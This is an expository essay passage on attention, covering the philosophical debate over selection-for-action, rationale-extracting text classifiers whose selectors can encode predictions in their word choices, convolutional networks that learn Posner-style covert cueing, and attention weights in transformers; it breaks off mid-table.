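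This shows that a missing N2pc does not always mean missing attention. Wu also argues that a signal tied to one kind of display cannot be an independent criterion at all. That does not follow, because a bathroom scale that works only up to 150 kilograms is still an independent measure of weight below that. Buehler could limit the N2pc criterion to displays with the target on one side. But that would probably exclude the circle experiment, because people had to compare a group on the left with a group on the right. Someone who attended equally to both might produce little difference between the two sides of the head.

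Wu argues more broadly that researchers take such signals to indicate attention only because they occur when people select a target for a task. If so, researchers cannot use the signals to test whether such selection is always attention. Buehler answers that researchers need only some clear cases of attention to start from. Similarly, doctors can validate a blood test on patients who plainly have a disease, without assuming that everyone with one of its symptoms has it. Buehler seems right, so an independent sign of attention is possible in principle, even if the N2pc cannot settle the case of the circles.

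### The light switch, the stair and the whistle

Everyday cases raise the same difficulty. Sebastian Watzl describes someone who comes home to a familiar room and switches on the light without focusing on the switch. Buehler describes a footballer walking up to take a penalty. The player remembers where the goal is, sees the goalkeeper peripherally and senses their own posture. All of this guides the walk, but the player seems to be attending only to the kick.

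Wu says of the light switch, as of Saint-Croix's uneven stair, that the attention is automatic and people don't notice it. The hand goes to the right place on the wall, so sight or memory must have supplied the location. Wu adds that people are generally bad at noticing their own automatic attention. For example, they move their eyes one to three times a second, or about 61,000 to 184,000 times in a waking day, and are unaware of most of these movements.

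The eye movements show that people often attend without noticing, so the feeling of not having attended to the switch is weak evidence that no attention occurred. They don't show that people attend to everything that guides them, yet Wu expects critics to prove that automatic attention is absent. Critics probably can't, because Wu relies on a textbook definition of attention as selection for further processing, and whatever guides the hand meets that definition.

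The appeal to automatic attention would be testable if it predicted something besides the response. For example, if people attend to the switch as they reach for it, they might find a faint mark beside it easier to spot than one elsewhere on the wall. If they spotted both equally well, that would be some evidence against automatic attention. Without such a prediction, no observation could conflict with Wu's claim. The claim would then work as a definition, which can be useful but isn't evidence that the person in the doorway was attending.

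Wu's view of limited resources rules out another possible test. Many psychologists think of attention as a resource that a demanding task can use up, and Joo and colleagues say that depleting it does not affect judgments of average size. Wu replies that selection may draw on a limited resource without being one. Broadbent's filter, for instance, is distinct from the limited brain capacity that makes it necessary. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that exhausting the resource would not show that attention had stopped.

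Buehler's other football example is a case of attention without a response. The referee's whistle briefly captures the player's attention, but the player does nothing about it. As with the loud bang, Wu broadens what counts as a response, this time to include holding something in mind or storing it in memory. *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* lists things that would then count as attended even if nobody is attending to them: the motion of the passing scene, which helps a walker keep their balance, a noise that makes someone anxious, and a stored bias that affects someone's reasoning.

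### Limiting what counts in a machine

A test for machines can count too many inputs as used in the same way. A neural network computes its response from all its inputs, so almost any change to a prompt or an image will shift some output probability, perhaps in the sixth decimal place. If we treat that probability as the response, it is true that the network uses nearly all its inputs, but the lawyer can't learn anything about the lease from that.

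One solution is to count an input only if changing it shifts the response by at least some threshold. The right threshold depends on the purpose. Suppose changing an applicant's stated sex lowers the probability of an interview by 0.02. That may look negligible for one person, but over 10,000 applicants it would mean about 200 fewer interviews.

Another solution is a contrast between inputs that could each have guided the response. Suppose the lawyer's model gave these probabilities:

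| Change to the lease | Answer "three months" | Answer "six months" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| The notice clause now has "six months" | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| The rent review clause now has "six months" | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Both changes affect the answer, but the answer follows the notice clause. This contrast also captures some of what Wu means by guiding. Garbling the notice clause might change the model's answer simply because the text no longer made sense. But when the clause changes to six months and the answer does too, the clause determines what the answer is.

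Wu could probably accept this contrast. Experiments on attention usually set a target against competitors, such as one voice against another, and the task determines which response matters. In a discussion with critics, Wu describes attention as the input state that guides a response, which does not require the effect to reach any particular size. Wu is also not very worried that the account finds attention everywhere, and says that whether it does depends on what counts as an action.

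Buehler would presumably want more than these two tests, because the circles pass both. Their average size has a large effect on the answer, and if the larger circles moved to the other side, people's answers would tend to move with them. For Buehler, some inputs that guide a response must be able to fail a criterion for attention. The criterion might be an internal signal that marks selected inputs, or evidence that processing one input leaves less capacity for the others. Researchers would first have to find such a signal in a network and check it against clear cases.

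A test of use does not need that further criterion, because the answer depends on the circles whether or not anything attended to them. As with the exam marks, comparing the effect of one input at a time with a threshold can still miss this dependence when many inputs each contribute a little. In a display of 32 circles, like Kimchi and Sabary's, enlarging one circle from 0.5 to 1.3 centimetres raises the average by only 0.025 centimetres, an eighth of the difference that their attentive participants detected 71% of the time. The threshold therefore has to apply to groups of inputs as well as to single ones.

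## Text classifiers that select a passage before they predict

Even a short text contains more groups of words than anyone could test. An engineer can try to avoid this problem by building a selection stage into the system. One network, the selector, chooses a few words of a text. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and produces the response. The design resembles Broadbent's filter, and it seems to meet the functional criterion exactly, because the selector chooses words to guide what the predictor does.

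Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built the first such system for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They called the selected words a rationale and wanted it to be short but sufficient for the same prediction as the full text.

### How the selector learns

Their main data came from a website where people review beers and rate each beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. The system had to predict the rating for one aspect from the text. For a review that gave five stars for appearance, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

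The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability. From these probabilities it draws a mask z, a list in which the entry for word t is 1 if the system keeps the word and 0 if it drops it. The predictor reads the kept words and outputs a rating ŷ. Training adjusts both networks together to lower a cost, where y is the reviewer's actual rating:

$$\text{cost}(z)=(\hat y-y)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

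The first term penalises wrong ratings, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises fragments by counting the switches between kept and dropped words. The selector is given no labels showing which words are right. Suppose it keeps three words from the middle of a review. The mask switches twice if the words are adjacent and six times if they are all separate. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the combined penalty for length and fragments is 7λ₁ for the adjacent words and 15λ₁ for the separate ones.

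Choosing words in this way makes training harder. Networks normally learn by small steps, each of which changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. This works only if the cost changes smoothly, and a yes-or-no choice changes abruptly. The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the selector's probabilities, but a review of 145 words, the average length in the data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ masks. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few masks and used a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

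$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the selector assigns to mask z for text x, 𝔼 is the average over masks, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. In effect, training makes masks with a higher loss less likely than masks with a lower loss. The estimates are noisy because the method samples so few of the possible masks.

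People who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too, so a model could predict the appearance rating from remarks about taste. To limit this, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged. They tested the system on 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. The system kept only 7% to 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the words it selected for appearance came from the right sentences, compared with 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A comparison model that ranked words by attention weights scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% for the same aspects. On a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, similar questions were slightly easier to find using a selected third or so of each question than using the full text.

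These were good results for 2016. They show that the selected words were usually on the right topic, but they don't show that the predictor relied on what the words mean.

### Information in the choice of words

Many researchers regard such models as faithful by design. They argue that the predictor never receives the unselected words, so those words cannot have contributed to the prediction. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) expresses this view in its title, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

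To see what the argument proves, write the whole system as

$$f(x)=g\big(m(x)\odot x\big)$$

where m is the selector, g is the predictor and ⊙ blanks out every word whose mask entry is 0. The predictor is blind to the unselected words, but the selector computed the mask from all of them. Now replace an unselected word. If the mask stays the same, g receives exactly the same text and its prediction cannot change. If the mask changes, g receives a different text and may predict something else. The guarantee therefore covers g, whereas the test for use applies to f.

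Suppose the selector has learned to pass on "the" when a review is positive and "a" when it is negative:

| Review | Word the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The beer has a lovely colour | the | positive |
| The beer has a dreadful colour | a | negative |

Both predictions are right, and selecting one word incurs almost no penalty. But both reviews contain both words, so neither word is evidence about the beer. Changing "lovely" to "dreadful" changes the prediction, so the system used "lovely" even though the predictor never received it. The selector classified the review and encoded the result in its choice of word.

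Deutsch and Deutsch's objection to a filter that lets a person's name through applies here too. The selector has to do much of the classifying to find the relevant words, and nothing in the training objective prevents it from doing the rest.

In this way, the choice of one word from 145 can signal any of 145 messages. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this point. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, the optimal solution passes on at most one feature.

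### Codes in trained models

Training can produce such codes. Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method of this type, L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. They then gave the same pixels to an independent network, which had been trained on randomly chosen parts of images and so could not have learned the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. A single pixel carries very little information about which digit is in an image, so L2X's predictor must have relied on which pixel the selector chose.

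In text, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration. In its experiments, Lei and colleagues' design was trained to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, and the selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". This is probably because most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the two networks could use some colours as a code for "positive" and others for "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the full text. But colour might be real evidence about a beer, so this case is less clear than the single pixel. The paper also suggests that such codes are less likely when the model predicts a graded rating, as in the original experiments, because a rating gives the selector more feedback.

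Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the mask encoded a model's decision by training another network to guess the decision from the mask alone, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the network guessed 69.1% of decisions correctly on film reviews (chance was 50%) and 41.4% on news topics (chance was 25%), but did no better than chance on a set of medical evidence. When the selector and predictor were trained separately, its accuracy on film reviews fell to 54.2%.

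Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor used the mask as a signal. Masks could reveal decisions for innocent reasons, for example if critics tend to put their complaints near the end of a review. Even so, the information was available to the predictor, and nothing in the design discouraged its use.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, found a beer review from which the selector gave the predictor only a full stop, and the predictor correctly answered "positive". They argue that this can happen even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Early in training, the selector may by chance pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor learns this association, and training then rewards the selector for strengthening it.

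A predictor trained on arbitrary fragments making up about 10% of each review reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may mostly have memorised the training reviews.

### Hidden decisions behind real evidence

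A problem is harder to notice when the selected words look reasonable than when the selector picks a full stop. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector, which has learned from human examples of good rationales, classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the answer positive. Someone who saw only the selected word would think the model had made an innocent mistake.

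In this case the predictor relies on the ordinary meaning of "disappointed", but "Iran" determined whether the predictor received that word. If a review contains both praise and complaints, a selector that has already classified the review can always select a passage that supports its classification.

An input can also determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could use the troponin level to choose between the two images and pass on only the chosen one, which would leave troponin out of the explanation. In artificial data with this structure, selectors trained jointly with their predictors passed on the feature that determined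 which others mattered only 24% to 62% of the time.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that the selected words explain a prediction only if we also understand why the selector chose them. They replaced single words in sentences from film reviews with near-synonyms and kept the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 23% of these cases for a model trained by Lei and colleagues' method, and in 34% for a newer model. In the newer model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would produce.

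This instability shows that the choice of words depends on details that people cannot easily identify from examples. It does not show that the selectors were using a code, because several selections may support the same prediction equally well, and a small change could determine which one is chosen.

### Repairs

One repair adds a third network, which is trained to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. Training penalises the selector if this network succeeds, so in the beer example the selector could no longer leave out "lovely". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested the idea on several selectors, including one that first predicts the label from the full text and so could encode the label in its choice of words.

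Jethani and colleagues instead trained the predictor on random masks. A random selection carries no information, so the predictor cannot learn a code and has to rely on the words or pixels themselves. *FR* (2022) makes the selector and predictor share the part of the network that reads the text, so that both extract similar information from it. Liu and colleagues added an attacker that looks for words that will make the predictor give the wrong answer, then trained the predictor to treat those words as uninformative. They show that the predictor should still treat real praise as a positive sign after this training, even though an attacker can find praise in many negative reviews, because praise is more common in positive ones.

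| Repair | Measure | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third network (*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*) | Share of selected words that match human marks | 68.4% | 85.7% |
| Random masks (Jethani and colleagues) | Digits an independent network recognises from the selected pixels | 56.9% | 86.7% |
| Shared reading (*FR*) | Overlap with human marks, out of 100 | 72.1 | 80.2 |
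| Attacker (Liu and colleagues) | Overlap with human marks, out of 100 | 72.1 | 76.2 |

The first row is for the selector that predicts the label first. The last two rows use the same beer reviews. Combining those two repairs raised the overlap to 82.7.

Prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed much of the problem. On hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues report a model that judged the service correctly 97.5% of the time, although the words it selected had an overlap score of only 33.5 with the words people had marked. But this overlap measures whether the selected words look like good reasons, which is not the same as faithfulness, so "disappointed" would score well in the review about Iran.

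Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can get around the third network by passing on all the relevant words plus a code, so that the predictor can read only the code. The selection would look better than before but still not explain the prediction. The third network was also only a partial fix in practice. On reviews of appearance alone, a network could still predict the label from the unselected words 73.6% of the time, down from 85.8%.

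Training the predictor on random masks seems the most convincing fix for codes, because the predictor then has no chance to learn one. In the artificial data, it also made the selector pass the deciding feature to the predictor every time. But it doesn't prevent a selector from choosing real evidence one-sidedly. A predictor trained on random masks would still treat "disappointed" as a negative word, regardless of why the selector chose it.

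Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting before selecting. The predictor reads the whole text and makes its prediction, the selector looks for a few words that support it, and a final check confirms that those words alone produce the same prediction. This avoids the loss of accuracy that selecting first often causes. On film reviews, three select-first models made 13% to 22% more errors than similar models that read everything. Predicting first guarantees that the selected words suffice for the prediction, but unlike selecting first, it doesn't support the claim that the other words played no part.

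Some recent methods also look for sufficient evidence. *TEFM* (2026) searches for the smallest set of features that supports a language model's classification, in tasks such as predicting patient deaths and detecting network intrusions. But if either of two sources would be enough to support the classification, this set may include only one, even when the model used both. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case* (2026) tests two extraction methods on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. One of them blanks out as much of the text as it can while preserving the model's prediction. The disagreement reported in the title doesn't show that the methods misidentified what the model used. If the model relied on legally irrelevant passages, a faithful method would select them, and a lawyer would rightly object.

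A component called a selector does not necessarily exclude any words. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral themes in text, trains a selector on words that people have marked as relevant. The system blends the selector's scores with ordinary attention weights and uses the result to average the vectors for all the words. Even a word with a weight of zero could still affect the prediction, because the encoder has already processed the whole text and may have mixed information about that word into the vectors for others.

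### A selector that has not read the rest

The selector can leak information about unselected words only because it has read them. The image network in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by viewing an image through a series of small glimpses. The first location is random. After each glimpse, the network updates a summary of what it has seen and uses it to choose the next location. After the last glimpse, it classifies the image. Choosing a location poses the same training problem as choosing words, so the paper also uses REINFORCE.

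In one test, the images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and each glimpse covered 8 by 8. The network misclassified 42.85% of digits with a single random glimpse and 1.29% with six, slightly fewer than a comparison network that read the whole image (1.35%). Six glimpses cover at most 384 of the 784 pixels, so more than half of each image never entered the system. If we repeat a run with the same random draws and change only the pixels outside the glimpses, every glimpse and the final answer must stay the same, so no stage of the system used those pixels.

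The guarantee holds only if the network receives nothing from the rest of the image. For larger, cluttered images, Mnih and colleagues added coarser views around each glimpse, the widest 48 pixels across in a 60-pixel-wide image. The network's error rate was 5.23%, against 7.83% for a standard image network, but it now had a blurred view of much of the image. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes a later design that chooses its first location from a low-resolution copy of the whole image. Details outside the glimpses could then affect which locations the network selects, and therefore its answer.

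A text selector with the same restriction would have to choose which clauses to read without seeing their text, perhaps from their headings. That may work for a lease with clear headings, but less well for a beer review.

When the selector reads the whole text, the mask shows only what the predictor could not have read. Suppose an employer screens applications with such a model, and the selected passage leaves out an applicant's sex. The employer cannot conclude that sex played no part in the prediction, since the selector read it. To check, the employer would have to change the stated sex, run the selector and predictor again, and compare the predictions. Alternatively, the employer could delete the statement before the selector reads the application. This prevents the system from using the statement, although it may still infer the applicant's sex from other details.

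## An image network that follows cues without an attention component

Engineers made the text classifiers selective by giving them a component that selects inputs. An image network can become selective without such a component by learning to use a mark in the image that tends to show where a target is. Psychologists use such marks to study covert attention, which is attending to something without moving one's eyes.

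### Posner's cueing task

In the best-known design, people look at the centre of a screen and press a key as soon as a small square appears on the left or right. *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980) describes a version in which a cue appears one second before the square and indicates the correct side 80% of the time. On some trials, a neutral cue indicates that both sides are equally likely. People responded fastest when the square appeared on the side they expected, slower after a neutral cue, and slowest when it appeared on the other side. They moved their eyes on fewer than 4% of trials and used the same key for both sides, so neither eye movements nor readiness to press a particular key explains the difference.

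Psychologists commonly treat this benefit as a sign of attention. In *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, for example, Posner, Cohen and Rafal infer that covert attention has moved when people detect targets more efficiently at the cued place than elsewhere.

However, people might simply need less evidence to respond to a signal where they expect one. In 1980, Posner and colleagues gave four reasons to prefer an attention mechanism with limited capacity over this explanation. The effect was stronger when a cue appeared on every trial than when one place stayed likely for a whole block of trials. Knowing where a letter would appear helped people detect it, but knowing which letter it would be did not. People could respond faster without making more errors. They also had little ability to prepare for two places at once unless the places were next to each other. Attention and a change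 in how much evidence is enough are now also competing explanations for the behaviour of neural networks.

### Training a network to find a tilted line

Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024), in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, trained networks on a version of Posner's task. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs, so the first layers apply the same analysis to every part of the image. Later layers, called dense layers, combine the results from all over the image. The networks were feedforward, meaning later layers send nothing back to earlier ones.

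Each image was noisy, and half of the images contained a faint tilted line on the left or right. A box marked one side as a cue. When there was a line, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The network had to answer only whether a line was present, and training adjusted its parameters to make it right as often as possible. Nobody told it what the box meant, and nothing in its design gave priority to a location or limited how much it could process. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI learns to pay covert attention*, the network had about 200,000 units and received each cue together with the image, so it could not prepare for the image in advance.

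The trained networks detected the line more accurately when it was inside the box. They also reproduced two other effects that psychologists attribute to covert attention. One is the set-size effect, in which a target becomes harder to find as the number of distractors increases. The other is contextual cueing, in which people find a target more easily in an arrangement of distractors they have seen before, because the arrangement predicts where the target will be.

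Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the networks with eighteen people on each of the three tasks. The networks matched people's results better than a mathematically optimal observer did. The cueing effects stayed the same when Srivastava and colleagues made the networks smaller, but they should have grown if they came from a shortage of processing capacity.

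*The Emergence of Selective Attention through Probabilistic Associations between Stimuli and Actions* describes an earlier and quite different network that became selective by learning regularities in its training data, without a gate to block irrelevant inputs.

### Weighting the evidence

The benefit can arise without the network analysing the area inside the box any better. This is easiest to see with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in a task. Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002) had already explained the effect in people in a similar way in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*.

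For each of the two places, the observer computes a likelihood ratio L. This is how many times more probable the pixels at that place would be if they contained the line than if they contained only noise. If the image has a line, it is at the cued place with probability 0.8 and at the other with probability 0.2. The evidence that the image has a line somewhere is therefore

$$\frac{p(\text{image}\mid\text{line})}{p(\text{image}\mid\text{no line})}=0.8\,L_{\text{cued}}+0.2\,L_{\text{other}}$$

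Suppose the ratio is 3 at the cued place and 1 at the other, which gives a total of 2.6. Swapping the two ratios lowers the total to 1.4, although the pixels are just as informative as before. Half of the images contain a line, so the observer should answer "yes" whenever the total is above 1. It would answer "yes" in both cases, but with 72% confidence in the first and 58% in the second.

With slightly different numbers, the cue also changes the answer. A place that contains only noise will often have a ratio below 1, because its pixels count against a line being there. Suppose one place has a ratio of 3 and the other 0.4:

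| Where the ratio is 3 | Calculation | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the cued place | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 2.48 | yes |
| At either place, with a neutral cue | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 1.70 | yes |
| At the other place | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3 | 0.92 | no |

A correct cue thus improves the observer's performance and a misleading one worsens it, as with Posner's participants, even though the observer has unlimited capacity. The observer also makes more false alarms inside the box, because it gives more weight there to noise that resembles a line.

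The same rule produces the set-size effect. If the line is equally likely to be in any of eight places, each place has a weight of one eighth. One ratio of 3 and seven of 0.4 then give a total of 0.725, and the observer misses a line that it would have detected with two places. Soni, Srivastava and Eckstein (2024) note in *Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks to Traditional Models of Covert Attention* that researchers often infer how covert attention works from this effect. The example shows that the effect alone cannot establish that capacity is limited.

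A more reliable cue makes the weights more unequal. If the cue is always right, the weights are 1 and 0, and the observer ignores the uncued place. Selecting a place can therefore be an extreme case of weighting it. *The footprints of visual attention during search* reports that a model of an observer that ignores uncued locations, but sees the cued ones no more clearly, often predicts how much cues help people search.

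### How single units produce the effect

An ideal observer shows that weighting would be enough, but a trained network may work differently. In a follow-up paper, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein examined every unit in ten trained networks, about 1.8 million in total. Using methods from neuroscience, they compared each unit's response to images with and without the line and the box.

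In the early layers, some units responded to the line and others to the box, each at a particular location. In later layers, units responded to both, and the box had more influence on their response to the line. In *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, a commentary on the study, Chapman and Denison (2025) report that most of the units tuned to the line, the box or both were in the first dense layer, which combines information from the two sides.

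Srivastava and colleagues identified four ways the box affects a unit's sensitivity to the line. Some units add the evidence from both places and give more weight to the cued one, as the ideal observer does. The other three types have no counterpart in the ideal observer. One is the "location-opponent" unit, which responds more to a line or box on one side and less to one on the other. Another combines adding with opposition, for example by adding the evidence for a line from both sides while responding in opposite ways to boxes on the left and right.

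The fourth mechanism depends on each unit outputting its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit starts at −3, a line adds 2 and a box adds 3. Without a box, the total is −3 or −1, so the unit outputs zero whether or not there is a line. With a box, it outputs 0 when there is no line and 2 when there is one. The unit therefore passes on information about the line only when the box is there, even though the box and the line each just add to its input. Srivastava and Eckstein (2024), in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*, found this effect in the last convolutional layer, so the cue has some influence before the dense layers combine the two sides.

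The researchers then looked for similar cells in recordings from the superior colliculus of mice, the midbrain structure whose suppression makes monkeys respond to the wrong target. The recordings came from Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022), *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, in which mice watched two striped patches and licked a spout when the cued one tilted. The cue raised the mice's sensitivity to the tilt (d′) from 1.36 to 1.64. Of the 311 cells analysed, 28% were significantly more active when the cue was on the side they responded to. Wang and colleagues concluded that the cue boosted activity for the cued place and did little to suppress activity for the other.

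In the same recordings, Srivastava and colleagues found cells that became less active in response to a cue, cells that added up signals from both locations, and location-opponent cells. The two analyses are compatible, because the average activity of many cells can rise while that of some cells falls. Some network units added up evidence for the target from both locations while responding in opposite ways to cues at those locations, but according to Fernandez, a science writer at the university, the mice had no such cells.

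Finding predicted cell types that earlier analyses had missed is impressive and makes the network a more plausible model of a trained mouse. But it doesn't show that those cells cause the mouse's cueing benefit, or that the mouse has no separate mechanism for attention. Training seems to matter in mice too, since *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus* reports that the cue's effect on cells in the deep layers of the colliculus increased as mice got better at the task.

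### Spoken cues

Because a box is part of the image, unlike a spoken instruction, a network can learn to detect the box and the line as a single pattern. Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026), in *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, tested whether networks could also learn to follow cues such as "attend left" or "monitor 3 o'clock". A convolutional network processed the image, while a separate language model turned the words into a list of numbers. Further layers combined the two outputs to determine whether a strongly tilted line was present among less tilted ones.

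When there were two possible locations and cues were right 80% of the time, the share of targets people detected was 10.2 percentage points higher after correct cues than after misleading ones, compared with 9.8 points higher for the network. Direct phrases such as "focus left" had a larger effect than negative ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock" in both people and the network.

In a four-location version that Skaza and colleagues presented on a poster, the difference in hit rates was 0.347 for people and 0.223 for the networks. The gap between people and networks was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they behave alike because the study included only eleven people and ten trained networks. People seemed to act as if the cue were right more than 90% of the time, while the networks weighted the evidence closer to the ideal.

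The networks could also use cue words that had not appeared in training, presumably because the language model already represented these words as similar to familiar ones. The language model, E5, is a transformer and so has attention layers, but they process only the words of the cue, so they can't select a location in the image. The claim in the study's title, that the network lacks built-in attention mechanisms, therefore applies only to how the network processes images and combines them with cues.

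### A network with attention layers and a memory

Other image networks do use attention layers. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, trained one on a task from research with monkeys. In each trial, the network receives seven images in sequence. A cue for one corner appears and vanishes, and after a blank image, four striped patches appear, one in each corner. In half of the trials, one patch later changes its angle. The network earns a reward for reporting a change, or for waiting until the end if there is none. The cue's shape shows how likely the cue is to be right, from 25%, which is chance with four corners, to 100%.

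The cue disappears before the patches appear, so the network needs a memory. It keeps one for each quarter of the image, and an attention layer computes its weights from the current image and these memories.

After a 100% cue, the network detected about 50% of 10-degree changes at the cued corner and about 15% at the opposite one. After a 25% cue, the two rates hardly differed. The 15% figure is harder to interpret because training never included a change at an uncued corner after a 100% cue.

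The attention weights were higher on the cue when it appeared, and on the cued corner just before a patch could change. To test whether the weights mattered, Morgan and colleagues forced them towards one corner. Doing this at the moment of the change affected how often and how fast the network reported the change, but doing it when the cue appeared had little effect. This is good evidence that the weights at the time of the change help to produce the response. However, the attention layer does not work as a filter, because the network adds the layer's output to the original image's features. Information from a corner can therefore reach the memory even if its weight is zero.

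Morgan and colleagues also trained two networks with the same attention layer, one on correct answers and the other on correct actions, instead of on rewards. Both performed reasonably well, but neither detected changes better at the cued place, and forcing their weights had minimal effect. An attention layer is therefore not sufficient for following a cue, nor is it necessary, since the convolutional networks followed cues without one.

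### Selection without a selector

We can apply the test for use to the ideal observer with the same numbers. When the ratio is 0.4 at both places, the total is 0.4 and the answer is "no". Replacing the pixels at the cued place with pixels whose ratio is 3 raises the total to 2.48, and the answer becomes "yes". Making the same replacement at the other place raises the total to only 0.92, and the answer stays "no". Relative to this replacement, the yes-or-no answer uses the cued place and not the other. If the box moves to the other side, the answer uses the place on that side instead.

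However, a clearer line at the uncued place, with a ratio of 5, would bring the total to 1.32 and change the answer. If we treat the observer's confidence as the response, even the weaker line there counts as used.

A trained convolutional network behaves similarly, but it has no selector whose output we could read. Suppose a network checks scans for tumours after radiologists have circled the suspicious areas. If it has learned to rely on the circles, it may miss tumours outside them. An engineer could test for this by moving a circle, leaving the rest of the scan unchanged, and comparing the network's answers. The engineer wouldn't need to know which units were responsible.

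It is harder to settle whether the network attends or merely uses some inputs more than others. On a functional view, the case that it attends is quite strong. The cue determines which place has more influence on the response, and researchers rely on a selective response when they attribute attention to bees. In UC Santa Barbara's *New PNAS paper using AI to identify new neuron types* (2025), the researchers' laboratory complains that almost all theories assume an "attention homunculus", an internal module that directs attention. The networks produce the behaviour without such a module, which fits the view that attention is an outcome of many processes and not a mechanism.

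Chapman and Denison think that the networks mostly learned which combinations of features go with a target. On this view, the cue improves the decision about whether a line is present but does little to change how the network represents the line. They add that people are far more flexible. Someone waiting for a ride can learn the colour of the car and immediately look out for that colour, without any training. The spoken-cue networks have some of this flexibility, since they can follow unfamiliar words, but only within a task on which they have been trained extensively.

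Posner's task also makes it hard to tell selection from weighting. A person repeating one of two voices has to keep the other voice out of what they say. In Posner's task, a target on the uncued side still calls for a "yes", so a good observer should give that side less weight but not ignore it.

Brain recordings give some reason to think that cues do more than this in people. Luck et al. (1994) found that cues strengthened the brain's sensory responses to attended targets and weakened those to unattended ones. But units in the convolutional networks also respond differently to a line when it is in the box. So a stronger response to cued targets does not by itself show that there is a separate attention mechanism.

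A second cue could separate the two explanations. For example, an experimenter could point people to one side, briefly show a tilted line on each side, and only then tell them which line to report. If this second cue is always right, the best strategy is to give all the weight to the side it indicates, whatever the first cue was. An observer that only weights evidence should do equally well whether the first cue was correct or misleading. Chapman and Denison cite experiments in which people still did better at the place the first cue had indicated, and worse elsewhere. The first cue must have affected what people perceived or retained before they knew which item mattered.

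Chapman and Denison, like Srivastava and colleagues, would not expect a convolutional network trained in this way to show the effect, because it could reach the right answer without using the first cue. This is still only a prediction, and it might change for a network that had to store the display in a memory too small to hold both lines accurately. Such a network would benefit from using the first cue to decide which line to store more precisely, and even a perfectly reliable second cue could not restore the detail lost from the other line.

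## Attention weights in transformer language models

A convolutional network can follow a cue without any attention layer, but a transformer language model has many attention layers. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read the attention weights for each token it writes. Software often displays them as a heat map over the prompt, with darker shading for higher weights. Even if the lawyer's model puts most of its weight on the notice clause as it writes "three", the figure may not have come from there. If the weights reliably showed the source, the lawyer could identify it without changing the lease and running the model again.

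### What a weight multiplies

An attention layer multiplies the value at each position by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer reads two tokens, and each value is a single number instead of a vector:

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 |
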